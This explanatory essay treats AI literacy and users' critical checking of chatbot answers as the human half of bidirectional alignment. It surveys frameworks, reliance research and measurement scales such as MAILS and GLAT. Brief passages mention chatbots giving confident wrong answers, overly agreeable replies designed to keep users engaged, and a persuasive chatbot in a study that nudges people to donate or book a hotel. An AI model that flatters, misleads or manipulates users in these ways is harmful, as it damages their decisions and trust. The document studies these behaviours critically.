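# AI Literacy and the Critical Evaluation of AI Outputs as the Human Side of Alignment

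## What AI literacy has to do with alignment

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills a non-specialist needs to understand, use and judge AI systems. It includes critically evaluating outputs, which means checking whether an AI answer is correct, complete and fit for the purpose before acting on it. Some researchers now count both as part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In their view, alignment includes both developers adapting AI systems to people and people learning to understand, question and work with those systems. Literacy teaching is part of the latter.

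A hypothetical case shows what that direction could add. A tenant who wants to leave her flat asks a chatbot how much notice she must give. It gives a clear answer of one month, but her lease requires two. She doesn't check the lease and ends up paying rent for a month after she has moved out. She would have avoided this loss if the chatbot had been right or if she had checked the lease.

The share of answers that lead to a mistaken act is the share that are wrong multiplied by the share of those wrong answers that people accept. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a chatbot gets 10% of such questions wrong and tenants accept half of the wrong answers. Then 5% of the questions lead to a mistaken act. Developers can halve that figure by halving the error rate, and teachers can do the same by halving the acceptance rate. But changing one rate can change the other. If developers cut the error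 rate to 5%, and tenants who notice the improvement stop checking and accept 90% of the wrong answers, 4.5% of the questions still lead to a mistaken act, and four fifths of the expected gain is lost.

### Alignment in two directions

Alignment in its usual sense deals with the system's errors. Developers try to specify what a system is for and get it to adopt that specification reliably, so that it produces the outcomes people intend without harmful side effects. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot interrupt should be quite sure it is the purpose they really want.

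In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) called this picture static and one-way. They argued that some harms emerge only when people use a system, and that use changes people in turn. One study they cite found that AI assistance altered how writers worked and how they saw their writing. They proposed instead "bidirectional human-AI alignment", a framework with two linked processes. Aligning AI to humans means building human specifications into the training, steering and customising of AI systems. Aligning humans to AI covers how people adjust their thinking and behaviour, and aims to support them in "understanding, critiquing, collaborating with, and adapting to AI advancements".

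A revised version appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in a track for position papers, which argue for a stance. *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) defines the human-directed process by its support for human agency. The process should empower people to think critically when they use AI, collaborate with it effectively, and adapt society's approaches so that AI benefits humanity. This small change in wording matters because the definition now starts from what people ought to gain, rather than from what researchers investigate (how people adapt), as it did in 2024.

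The idea of two-way alignment has attracted a following. In *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) proposed a workshop on it for the April 2026 CHI conference, the main meeting on human-computer interaction. They report more than 100 submissions to an earlier workshop and over 100 participants at an earlier session, and the organisers include staff of Google, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The workshop's four themes are choosing values, designing interfaces, evaluating alignment and the long-run co-evolution of people and AI. Teaching is not a theme, and the closest reference to it is "lifelong learning" in a list of keywords. The enthusiasm is therefore for two-way alignment in general, and less clearly for AI literacy.

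### Where literacy sits in the framework

The human-directed half of the framework has two branches. The behavioural branch covers how people work with AI systems as assistants, partners or tutors, how those systems affect individuals and societies, and how researchers can study the effects. The cognitive branch centres on how people might learn to perceive, explain and critique AI. Literacy belongs to the cognitive branch, which Shen and colleagues divide further.

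They place a group of studies called "Educating and Training Humans" under "Perceiving and Understanding AI". This group includes explicit training courses and AI literacy, which they describe broadly as the core competencies less technical people need to use AI and collaborate with it. The frameworks in the next section describe these competencies in more detail. They put research on explanations, in which a designer makes the system's workings or its answers easier to interpret, in a neighboring group.

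The other heading, "Critical Thinking around AI", covers studies of trust and reliance, meaning whether people judge a system competent and how far they act on its output. It also covers auditing, where people examine a system for bias, errors or breaches of ethical and legal standards, and what the framework calls recalibration, where users correct their understanding of how the system works and how dependable it is.

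The tenant's mistake involves both AI literacy and critical evaluation. Knowing that a chatbot can give a confident answer about a lease it has never processed is literacy, and taking the lease out of the drawer to check that answer is critical evaluation. A person can know this and still not check, and much of the evidence on literacy teaching concerns how often that happens.

In this framework, "aligning humans" means helping people to understand and criticise AI systems, including to recognise risky behaviour and stop it, not teaching them to obey. The phrase is unfortunate because it suggests bending people to suit machines, and some of the wording makes this worse, such as a heading in the 2024 text about recalibrating cognition "to align with AI". Under that heading, Shen and colleagues make a milder point, that people adjust their confidence in a system to its capability and track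 record, which can mean lowering it. The word "adapt" is still a worry because it implies that users should do the work of changing when developers could do more of it. A later section discusses this.

There is also a limit on whom literacy can help. Shen and colleagues use "humans" to mean both AI users and people who never use an AI system but are affected by one. They mention biased hiring algorithms among the risks that motivate alignment. A recruiter can reject such an algorithm's ranking, but the applicant at the bottom of it cannot, however well she understands machine learning. Better judgement by the recruiter or a better algorithm might protect her, but a course for applicants would at most help her to complain.

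The framework is based on a literature review, which cannot show that teaching works. The team retrieved 34,213 records, kept the 2,136 whose title or abstract contained at least one of their keywords, and screened those against six research questions. This left 411 papers, most of them from January 2019 to January 2024. Two authors then coded each paper by the parts of the framework it investigated, with a raw agreement of 0.78, not corrected for chance. The result is a count of what researchers have studied, in which a paper on a training course gets the same label whether or not the course helped its students.

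Many of the studies counted dealt with explaining AI decisions, but few dealt with teaching people general skills for understanding and criticising AI. In the 2025 version, Shen and colleagues still call AI literacy underexplored and report a significant gap in research on training people towards appropriate knowledge, trust and reliance. Some of this gap may come from where they looked. They searched mainly conferences on human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning, with additions from AI ethics. Their list includes no education journals, and they acknowledge that their papers come mostly from computing. The search also closed in early 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it missed nearly all the research on how to teach people about chatbots.

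Shen and colleagues (2024) claim that AI literacy plays a fundamental role in ensuring that people understand and use AI correctly, but they offer this as a reason for more research and do not test it. A result they cite elsewhere in the paper gives reason for caution. Shen and Huang found that explanations AI developers and researchers considered effective did not help people detect an AI system's errors. Their experiment tested explanations rather than AI literacy lessons, but both are meant to help people catch more mistakes by improving their understanding.

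### Reliance and the ways it goes wrong

Judging whether teaching helps requires distinguishing reliance on AI from trust in it. Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, while trust is an attitude toward the system. A driver who distrusts a navigation app but follows its directions because he is late is relying on it without trusting it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), which reviews the history of research in this area, treats trust and reliance as related but distinct, with no simple linear relation between them. People who report on a questionnaire that they are more wary of AI after a lesson may therefore not act any differently.

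Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, as the tenant did. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, definitions from different disciplines agree that it is typically unintentional, arises from a mismatch between what the user expects and what the system can do, and leads to measurable failures of judgement or oversight. This is the most direct reason to teach AI literacy, since lessons might correct users' expectations.

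Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring an AI output that is right. For example, a man pastes an email from "his bank" into a chatbot, which replies that it is probably a scam. He types in his password anyway because the chatbot gave him a wrong train time last week. Known causes of underreliance include distrust after past errors, overestimating one's own abilities, not being able to see how a system reached its answer, and existing discomfort with automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described overreliance and underreliance on automation as misuse and disuse, and treated them as opposite failures.

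Appropriate reliance is accepting AI outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. For example, a home baker asks a chatbot to halve a recipe. She uses the new quantities of flour and butter, but notices that the salt has gone up from one teaspoon to two and corrects it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure these behaviours, defines appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

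That definition excludes some people who get good results. If a system is right 90 times in 100 and someone accepts everything it produces, she gets 90 right answers, perhaps far more than she would have managed alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* does not count this as appropriate reliance, because she is merely complying. This matters in the ten cases where the system is wrong, and it matters more if the system gets worse or she moves on to questions it handles badly, because she would still accept every answer. Someone who rejects every AI answer also shows no judgement, even though she rejects all the wrong ones.

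Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and overlook evidence against it. For example, a traveller whose phone shows gate 14 walks there even though the board above his head shows gate 41. Automation bias is one cause of overreliance, which is when someone accepts a wrong output. Researchers also discuss other causes, such as complacency. The tenant is a borderline case of automation bias because the evidence against the chatbot's answer was in her kitchen, but she never took it out.

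The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, summarises the evidence on automation bias. In aviation and in monitoring tasks, people who worked with older, non-AI automation both acted on its wrong advice and overlooked problems it had failed to flag. Researchers have since found automation bias in AI-assisted decisions too, including medical diagnosis, though its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Unflagged problems don't fit well into a choice between accepting and rejecting an output. If a chatbot summarises a lease and leaves out the clause on notice, every sentence may be true and there is nothing to reject. Critical evaluation therefore has to cover completeness.

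Whether lessons can help depends partly on why people do this. Users may think the system's judgement is better than their own, or they may miss signs that something is wrong, and a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias. The survey lists two possible remedies: helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, and addressing the shortcuts. A lesson can plausibly do the first. It is much less clear that it can do the second, because someone who already knows that chatbots make mistakes may still not spend five minutes checking an answer.

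The framework leaves three questions open. The first is whether AI literacy can be measured. If people who rate themselves as literate are no better at spotting wrong answers, a course that raises their ratings has achieved little. The second is whether teaching improves reliance. To find out, researchers must give people a mix of right and wrong answers, because a lesson that makes people suspicious of everything will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, and an experiment with only wrong answers would make that lesson look successful. The third is who should bear the burden of the errors that remain, the tenant who could have checked her lease or the company whose chatbot gave her a confident answer about a lease it had never processed.

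## Frameworks and teaching programmes for AI literacy

Researchers need a definition of AI literacy before they can measure it or test whether teaching it changes what people do with AI answers. Universities and international bodies have defined it by publishing frameworks, which are structured lists of what a learner should know and be able to do. Most frameworks call these items competencies. Frameworks are good evidence of what experts think people should learn, but they don't show whether learning it helps anyone reject a wrong answer or accept a right one, because the experts draw mostly on earlier publications and consultations, and rarely on experiments with learners.

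### From knowing what AI is to judging what it produces

Many later writers start from the definition in Long and Magerko's *What is AI Literacy?* (2020), which describes AI literacy as a set of competencies that lets people evaluate AI technologies critically, communicate and collaborate with AI, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. To build a list of these competencies, Long reviewed 150 documents, including research on teaching AI to beginners, university syllabuses, opinion polls and papers on AI ethics, and consulted Magerko. They kept an idea if it fitted their definition, had support from numerous sources and looked useful to designers and educators. They say the list is not exhaustive and present it as a starting point for discussion.

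The list has 17 competencies under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it, and how people perceive it. Nine of them concern how AI works, including the steps of machine learning and what sensors are. The competency most relevant to the tenant who trusted a chatbot about her notice period concerns AI's strengths and weaknesses. It involves knowing which problems AI handles well and using that knowledge to decide when to use AI and when to use human skill. That could help her decide whether to ask the chatbot at all, but none of the 17 competencies covers checking a particular answer. This is understandable in a paper from April 2020, when far more people encountered AI through film recommendations or voice assistants than as a source of written advice.

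Lessons on AI's strengths and weaknesses also go out of date. Long and Magerko wrote that humans remained better at most tasks requiring creativity, emotion, knowledge transfer and social interaction. Someone who learned that in 2020 and never updated it would now misjudge much of what AI systems can do.

Ng, Leung and colleagues reviewed the early literature a year later, in *Conceptualizing AI literacy* (2021), and arrived at four dimensions: know and understand, use and apply, evaluate and create, and ethical issues. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, explains that the first three follow Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning goals from remembering facts to creating something new, while ethics applies across all three. Checking an AI's answer falls under "evaluate", which the taxonomy places near the top, as something learners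 reach after understanding and use. This order makes sense for judging how good a system is, but it fits the tenant less well, since she only had to read a page of her lease.

For *Generative AI Literacy* (2024), Annapureddy, Fornaroli and Gatica-Perez searched five databases in December 2023 for the phrase "generative AI literacy" and found six papers, only one of which gave even a loose definition. They then drew up twelve competencies from a broader, non-systematic reading. Four cover knowledge of AI and practice with it: basic AI literacy, how generative models work, what the tools can and cannot do, and how to use them. Four are technical skills: detecting AI-generated content, assessing outputs, writing prompts, and programming or adapting models. The last four are knowing the contexts where people use generative AI, its ethical implications, its legal aspects, and how to keep learning.

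The tenant lacked the sixth competency, assessing outputs. Annapureddy and colleagues expect a user to verify content against trusted sources, select what is useful and adapt it to her purpose. Their example is a person who writes an essay with a chatbot and checks the facts. They keep this separate from the fifth competency, telling AI-made content from human-made content. The distinction matters in the tenant's case because knowing that a chatbot had written her answer did not help her see that it was wrong.

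Their list also describes what could go wrong without each competency. For knowledge of capacities and limitations, the risk is over-reliance. They call these implications mostly speculative because there was hardly any research to draw on. The claim that knowing a tool's limits prevents over-reliance is therefore a hypothesis, although teachers could easily read it as a finding.

UNESCO published separate AI competency frameworks for students and teachers in 2024. The student framework has twelve competencies, one for each combination of four strands (a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design) and three levels (understand, apply, create). The teacher framework has fifteen competencies in five strands. No student strand is named for checking AI answers, and the closest is the human-centred mindset, which starts from people's agency over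 AI.

The most recent large framework, and the most explicit about outputs, is the AILit Framework for primary and secondary schools. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission released a draft in May 2025 and the final text on 18 June 2026, as *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD / European Union, 2026). In a launch post with the same title, Rowe (2026) reports that over 2,000 people from more than 100 countries commented on the draft. The final version has 19 competences in four domains:

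- Engage with AI (seven competences) covers recognising AI, understanding how it produces outputs, and judging those outputs.
- Create with AI (four) covers using it to develop one's own ideas.
- Manage AI (four) covers deciding what to hand over to it and keeping watch on the result.
- Shape AI (four) covers how people design, test and improve AI systems.

Each competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level, with a classroom activity for each. The third competence under Engage with AI is to evaluate whether to accept, revise or reject AI outputs, which is very close to critical evaluation as defined in section 1. It accounts for both kinds of error, since a learner who accepts every output or rejects every output has not met it.

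### A classroom task, worked through

At the intermediate level of that competence, pupils plan an itinerary for a tourist visiting their hometown. The teacher gives them AI-generated restaurant recommendations. Small groups check these against other sources to find any that are outdated, inaccurate or "hallucinated" (made up by the system), then use their own knowledge of the town to decide whether the places would appeal to a visitor.

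Suppose the tourist arrives on a Monday with a vegetarian child, and the list has four restaurants on it. The restaurants here are invented, but a group would work through them roughly like this:

1. The harbour café's own website gives the same address and opening hours as the AI text, and its menu has several vegetarian dishes. The group accepts it.
2. The pizzeria exists, but the AI text has it open every day and its website has it closed on Mondays. The group revises the itinerary and moves the pizzeria to Tuesday.
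3. The "Old Mill Grill" has no website and no entry on the map, and nobody in the class has heard of it. One pupil rings the tourist office, which hasn't either. The group rejects it.
4. Everything the AI text states about the steakhouse is true, but it serves nothing the child would eat. The group rejects it too.

At the advanced level, pupils also have to justify each decision, because a recommendation can be correct and still not suit the person it is for, as with the fourth restaurant.

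The activity covers whether an answer is correct and fit for purpose, but not whether it is complete. The intermediate level refers to "accuracy and relevance", and a group could check all four restaurants without noticing that the best vegetarian place in town is missing from the list. Pupils who know the town might notice, but the teacher would have to ask whether anything was missing, since people tend to overlook what an automated system has not flagged.

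Some of the recommendations have to be sound, and pupils have to get credit for accepting them, or the exercise will only teach suspicion.

More seriously, the classroom removes the difficulty that caught the tenant. The teacher has told the pupils to check, given them time, and picked a subject they know, whereas at home nobody tells them that an answer needs checking. A pupil might do this exercise well every time and still act on the next chatbot answer without looking anything up. The activity teaches how to check, but only a study of later behaviour could establish whether it also makes checking more likely.

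### Three differences between the frameworks

The frameworks differ in how much they emphasise knowing how AI works versus checking what it produces. Long and Magerko's list is mostly about how AI works. Annapureddy and colleagues have one competency for assessing outputs and three for background knowledge. One of the AILit Framework's 19 competences is directly about judging an output, though others touch on it. For instance, under Manage AI, pupils compare outputs with the result they wanted and learn when to redirect the system or do the work themselves.

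Knowing something about how AI works plausibly helps people check its answers. Annapureddy and colleagues want users to understand that a generative model composes new text, whereas a search engine retrieves existing pages. A tenant who knew this would have less reason to assume that the words "one month" came from a source. But this is only a general reason to be careful, and it applies equally to the chatbot's right answers, so she would still need the lease to know that this answer was wrong.

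The frameworks also differ on the decision not to use AI. Long and Magerko treat it mainly as a matter of ability, with people doing the tasks they do better than AI. Annapureddy and colleagues add the social setting. Their ninth competency is to judge when generative AI is appropriate, and their example is a student who learns her university's rules on using it in assignments. The AILit Framework goes further with an activity in which the teacher calls out everyday tasks and pupils walk to corners of the room marked "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure", defend their choice, and switch corners if a classmate convinces them. Rowe writes that refusing to use AI can be a responsible and informed choice.

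Hossain surveyed 382 undergraduate writers at one public university in the United States and conducted 14 interviews. He found that about 13% declined to use AI for ethical rather than practical reasons, and he argues that current frameworks don't account for these students. His data come from a single campus, and the final AILit text answers part of his criticism, but he is right about measurement. A student who never asks the chatbot has no answer to accept or reject, so most of the measures in later sections can't be used to score her.

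Third, the frameworks differ in how they treat the companies and institutions behind AI systems. Long and Magerko include accountability, transparency and bias among the ethical issues that people should be able to describe. Annapureddy and colleagues add that users should know their legal rights. The AILit Framework addresses this more directly than either. Its advanced activities include analysing how companies or institutions may build and deploy AI to serve particular interests, and examining whether features such as "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies exist to keep people using an app. Under Shape AI, pupils also read model cards, which describe a system's training data, intended uses and limitations.

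A friendly, confident tone can be one reason people don't check an AI system's answers. A pupil who has learned that this tone can be a design choice has some reason not to treat it as a sign of accuracy. When an answer is bad, she can also question whether the company should have released the system in that state, as well as whether she should have believed the answer.

Despite these differences, all five frameworks cover some understanding of how AI works, competent use, judging AI and thinking about ethics. Their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent expert judgements would be, because their writers read each other's work. Annapureddy and colleagues quote Long and Magerko's definition and make general AI literacy the first of their twelve competencies. The knowledge statements in the AILit Framework cite Ng and colleagues as well as Long and Magerko.

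### What programmes teach

*AI Literacy in K-12 System*, by Lazzari and Alioto, reviews twelve literature reviews of school teaching published between 2022 and 2024. The most common teaching methods were projects, case studies, games and hands-on activities, with more games for young children and more projects in secondary schools. Ethics featured heavily in how researchers described AI literacy, but one of the twelve reviews, which looked at this directly, found that lessons concentrated on how AI works and gave less room to its effects on society. Few of the reviews reported much about what pupils learned, partly because good tests did not exist.

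National programmes have since moved towards chatbots. In February 2025 Estonia announced AI Leap, a partnership between the government and private companies. It planned to give about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades free access to AI applications from September 2025 and to train about 3,000 teachers, with vocational schools and a new year group to follow in 2026. Unlike a lesson on sensors, such a scheme lets pupils practise on the tools they will go on using. But they also use the tools more, so if the training doesn't improve their judgement, they could act on more wrong answers.

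For adults, the best-known course is probably Elements of AI, which the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched in 2018. It is free and online, and requires no programming. Its six parts cover what AI is, problem solving, AI in the real world (including some probability), machine learning, neural networks and the implications for society. It carries two European university credits, conventionally 50 to 60 hours of study, and more than a million people have signed up. The content reflects its date, and resembles Long and Magerko's list more than the AILit Framework. Graduates should be able to explain what a neural network does, but we can't tell from enrolment figures whether they check chatbot answers more often than other people do.

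Workplace training is the most practical of the three. Microsoft's *Use the AI Literacy Framework to clarify decisions* is a module in which school staff apply the AILit competences to their own work. In one example, staff use AI to produce comment starters but not final comments, and they write that limit into the task description so that the boundary between the AI's drafting and the human's judgement is visible from the start. Unlike in the restaurant exercise, the organisation has decided beforehand that a person writes the final version. Staff still have to judge the output, but less depends on whether they feel like checking it that day. More employers may want such modules, since EU law now requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, as the European think tank interface explains.

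### Whether "AI literacy" means anything

Some educators think "AI literacy" is an empty term. In *Does "AI Literacy" Actually Mean Anything?*, Hendrick goes through the definition in the May 2025 AILit draft phrase by phrase and finds nothing distinctive in it. He argues that "technical knowledge" of AI is mathematics, statistics and computer science, which schools already know how to teach, and that the knowledge needed to create with AI depends on what is being created. A pupil who writes with it needs to understand composition, and one who makes images needs to understand visual design. He thinks teachers could not plan a lesson around "future-ready attitudes" or assess them.

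Hendrick's stronger argument draws on the psychologist Dan Willingham, who holds that thinking critically about a subject depends on knowing the subject, so critical thinking is not a general skill that people can learn once and apply anywhere. If that is right, a general lesson in evaluating AI outputs will do little for somebody who knows nothing about the topic of the output. Hendrick would rather schools taught probability, grammar and rhetoric, along with specific knowledge of how AI systems work and what they can and cannot do.

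Defenders of the term have a few replies, some better than others. *From Digital Literacy to AI Literacy* (Memarian and Doleck, 2026) reviewed 72 studies and concluded that educators should see AI literacy as an extension of core literacies. Hendrick could accept this and still ask what the extension adds. *Critical AI Literacies for Higher Education*, a teaching guide from the University of Missouri–Kansas City, argues that skills with a particular interface become outdated, whereas literacies are lasting habits of attention that help people decide what matters. This explains why someone might choose the word "literacy", but it doesn't show that lessons can produce those habits.

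The final AILit text is less open to the charge of vagueness. According to Digital Watch's *OECD publishes AI literacy framework for schools* (2026), AI-literate learners have the knowledge, skills and attitudes to understand how AI works, judge what it produces, and use it ethically, responsibly and creatively. The definition still includes attitudes, but each competence now comes with concrete activities that a teacher could run the next day, such as the restaurant exercise, in which a class might ring the tourist office about the Old Mill Grill. Rowe also reports that the people consulted wanted a resource for existing lessons rather than a new subject, which is much of what Hendrick wants for the timetable.

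His point about subject knowledge still holds, and the restaurant exercise supports it. The pupils do well because the restaurants are in their own town. If the restaurants were in a city they had never visited, they could still look up opening hours, but they would be much worse at noticing that something was odd. In the advanced history activity, where pupils compare AI-generated interpretations of an event, a pupil who knows the period will need far less help from the sources.

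Willingham's position still leaves a narrower role for AI literacy. In the passage Hendrick quotes, he also says that people can learn strategies for monitoring their own thinking that make critical thinking more likely. "Before acting on this, find the document it is supposed to describe" is one such strategy. The tenant would have understood the clause in her lease without knowing statistics or having a law degree, but she needed a reason to check it. On this view, a general lesson can prompt people to check and show them where to find the answer, while subject knowledge determines how much they notice without looking anything up.

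This lets researchers test the dispute over the word. If a general lesson improves people's decisions about AI answers on topics it never covered, "AI literacy" names a real, teachable ability. If it helps only with subjects people already knew, Hendrick is largely right, and schools would do better to spend the time teaching the subjects themselves.

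## How AI literacy is measured

To find out whether a general lesson improves people's decisions about AI answers, researchers need a way to score people. Most use a self-report scale, a questionnaire in which people rate their own AI literacy. Others use a knowledge test, which has right and wrong answers, or an observed task, in which researchers record what people do with an AI system. Knowledge tests and observed tasks both count as performance tests because they measure what people can do rather than how they rate themselves.

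*A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 13 self-report instruments and only three performance-based ones. Self-report questionnaires are cheap, quick and easy to compare across groups, but people can sincerely overrate their own skill. Someone who lost a month's rent by relying on a chatbot might still rate her ability to use one at eight out of ten.

### Rating yourself from 0 to 10

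Carolus, Koch and colleagues (2023) present the Meta AI Literacy Scale, one of the most detailed of these questionnaires, in *MAILS*. They wrote statements to match Ng and colleagues' four dimensions and added others on what they call self-management, such as keeping up with new AI applications and noticing when AI is influencing a decision. On 3 and 4 November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, 300 German-speaking adults rated themselves on 68 draft statements from 0 (the ability is hardly there) to 10 (almost perfect). Nearly a fifth said they had never used AI.

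The team then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for checking which statements people tend to rate alike. The eight groups they had expected did not fit the ratings well, so they dropped weak statements and rearranged the rest. The final version has 34 statements:

- AI literacy has 18: six on using AI, six on knowing and understanding it, three on detecting it and three on ethics.
- Creating AI has four, on designing and programming new applications.
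- AI self-efficacy has six, on solving problems with AI and keeping up to date. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that she can do something.
- AI self-competency has six, on resisting AI's influence and on handling emotions such as frustration.

Carolus and colleagues changed the structure after seeing the data, so they describe their approach as exploratory and ask others to check it on new samples. The same structure fitted well in a second sample of 219 people.

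A typical statement about using AI is "I can use AI applications to make my everyday life easier". The statement closest to critical evaluation is "I can assess what the limitations and opportunities of using an AI are", which concerns AI in general. None of the 34 statements is about checking a particular answer. Carolus and colleagues expected evaluation to go with creation, as in Ng's scheme, but people's ratings of their ability to evaluate AI rose and fell with their ratings of how much they knew about it. The scale therefore can't distinguish people who know about AI from people who judge it well.

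The three statements on persuasion have a different problem, which is that underreliance can score as literacy. People rate how far they agree with claims such as "I can prevent an AI from influencing me in my everyday decisions". Someone who ignores every AI answer, including the right ones, could truthfully give herself ten.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a measure by its reliability and its validity. A reliable measure gives consistent scores, and researchers usually report this as Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who score well on one question also score well on the others. If the questions all vary by similar amounts, alpha depends only on their number, $k$, and the average correlation between them, $\bar{r}$:

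$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

By convention, a Cronbach's alpha of 0.7 is acceptable. *Meta AI literacy scale* (Koch, Carolus and colleagues, 2024) reports alphas above 0.90 for the overall AI literacy score and for the six statements on using AI. For six statements, an alpha of 0.90 implies an average correlation of 0.6 between them, which is very high, partly because some of the statements are worded alike. One is about using AI applications to make everyday life easier and another is about interacting with AI so that everyday tasks get easier, so people who agree with the first will generally agree with the second. The persuasion statements had the lowest alpha, 0.66.

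Validity concerns whether a score means what researchers take it to mean. Koch and colleagues stress that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the questionnaire itself. For example, if an employer uses the scale to find out which staff feel ready for a new AI tool, the scores may be valid for that purpose but no use for deciding who should check the tool's output.

To test validity, Koch and colleagues listed what should be true if the scale measures AI literacy, then looked for evidence. For example, they expected frequent users to score higher, and people who used AI more in everyday life did rate themselves as better at using it (a correlation of 0.46). This is fairly weak support, since people reported both their use and their skill themselves, and someone can use a chatbot daily without judging its answers any better. Koch and colleagues had no data on whether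 scores rise after people take a course, or on whether the scale measures something distinct from general cognitive ability. Lintner's review rates the evidence for the scale's structure and consistency as strong, but notes that nobody had checked the content of the statements with the kind of people who would answer them.

Researchers often use such scales to evaluate teaching by checking whether scores rise after a course. In the pilot study *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), 14 people filled in the scale before and after working with an AI "thinking partner". Scores rose significantly on eight of nine dimensions, and the average for applying AI went from 36.6 to 53.0 out of 60. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell whether these people became more skilled or only more confident.

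The exception was persuasion literacy, which rose from 25.4 to 25.9 out of 30. The study's explanation is that people may need targeted teaching to resist AI persuasion. Participants may also have had little room to improve, because they had already rated themselves 8.5 out of 10.

Some researchers have started to measure behaviour alongside the scale. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, point out that evaluations of AI literacy tools typically rely only on self-reports. They used a ten-statement version of the scale and then recorded whether people gave money to a persuasive chatbot or booked the hotel it was promoting.

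### Questions with right answers

In 2023 Hornberger, Bewersdorff and Nerdel published a general AI literacy test for university students, with 30 multiple-choice questions and one sorting task. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), in *GLAT*, found no equivalent for generative AI, so they developed one. They drew 25 concepts from 19 documents, including journal articles and material from AI companies, and wrote one question for each concept. Each question had four options, and the wrong ones reflected common misconceptions.

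About 200 students answered the questions in a trial. A question's difficulty is the share of people who answer it correctly, so a higher number means an easier question. One question describes an AI summary of a research paper on screen time and children's attention and gives four options for what to do next. The correct option is to check the summary against the original paper, and 72% of students chose it, for a difficulty of 0.72.

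Students found another basic question much harder, about how a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text. Only 27% chose the correct answer, that it predicts the next word from the words before it, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. One of the wrong options was that the model analyses and summarises web content.

Jin and colleagues also calculated how well each question discriminates, meaning how strongly a right answer goes with a high score on the whole test. They dropped five questions that scored below 0.3. One was about why model alignment matters, and only 30% answered it correctly. The intended answer appears to be that alignment makes AI systems safer and better at reflecting human values. One of the options marked wrong was that alignment makes a model's responses fit users' requests better. Many people in the field would call that a fair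 description of part of alignment, so a student who knew the subject could easily have chosen it.

The 20 remaining questions went to 355 students, and Jin and colleagues fitted a model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the person's ability, $\theta$, and on two properties of the question, its difficulty $b$ and its discrimination $a$:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

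Average ability is zero. On an invented question with difficulty $b = 0$ and discrimination $a = 1.5$, a student of average ability has a 50% chance of answering correctly, a student one unit above average has an 82% chance, and a student one unit below has an 18% chance. With a smaller $a$, these chances would be closer together and we would learn less about the student from the answer. In this model, a higher difficulty means a harder question, unlike in the simple percentages. The test, GLAT, is most precise for people somewhat below average, at $\theta = -0.8$, so it is good at finding students who need help but worse at ranking those who already know a lot.

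GLAT's alpha was 0.80, which is lower than for the questionnaire's statements on using AI but reflects a better sort of consistency. By the earlier formula, 20 questions with an alpha of 0.80 have an average correlation of only about 0.17, as one would expect from questions on copyright, bias and word prediction that don't repeat each other. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025), a later study that used GLAT, reports a similar alpha of 0.76 and corrects scores for guessing. The usual correction deducts a third of a mark for each wrong answer on a four-option test, so someone who guesses at random and gets 5 right and 15 wrong scores zero.

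The most useful part of Jin and colleagues' work tests whether GLAT scores predict how well people perform with a chatbot's help. They recruited 83 students with medical, nursing or other healthcare backgrounds, who took GLAT, a self-report scale on ChatGPT skills, and a short chart-reading test. The students then interpreted charts of nurses' teamwork, first alone and then, with new data, with help from a chatbot built on GPT-4o. With the other scores held constant, students who were one standard deviation higher on GLAT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the chatbot-assisted task. Self-rated ChatGPT skill had no reliable effect, and its estimate was slightly negative (-0.16).

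This is probably the best direct comparison of a knowledge test with a questionnaire, but the sample was small (83 students) and the GLAT result only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.04). The ability to read charts was a better predictor than GLAT (0.32), which fits Hendrick's argument that judging an answer depends on knowing the subject. Jin and colleagues had given the chatbot background material to make its answers more accurate, so the task mainly rewarded students for getting good help and depended little on catching wrong answers.

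GLAT has four questions on judging AI output, and the right answer to each is the cautious one. The right answers are to compare a chatbot's claims with other sources, go back to the original paper, doubt that a chatbot can summarise today's financial markets, and not assume a polished video is genuine. A student who distrusted all AI output would do well on these questions. Choosing the right answer also doesn't show that a student would act on it.

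### Watching people work

Tasks in which researchers observe people using AI come closest to measuring what this field needs to know. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), 13- to 15-year-olds in a French school each solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts had the information the chatbot needed and three left out something important, but the researchers didn't tell the pupils this. They recorded whether pupils used the prompt or wrote their own, whether they judged the chatbot's answer to be correct, and whether they asked a follow-up question.

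Clerc and colleagues mixed good and bad prompts, which let them measure how well a pupil tells the two apart separately from how readily she accepts prompts of any kind. A simple count of rejections would combine these two things. Pupils' ratings of themselves did not reliably predict any of this behaviour. The section on short lessons has more on this result.

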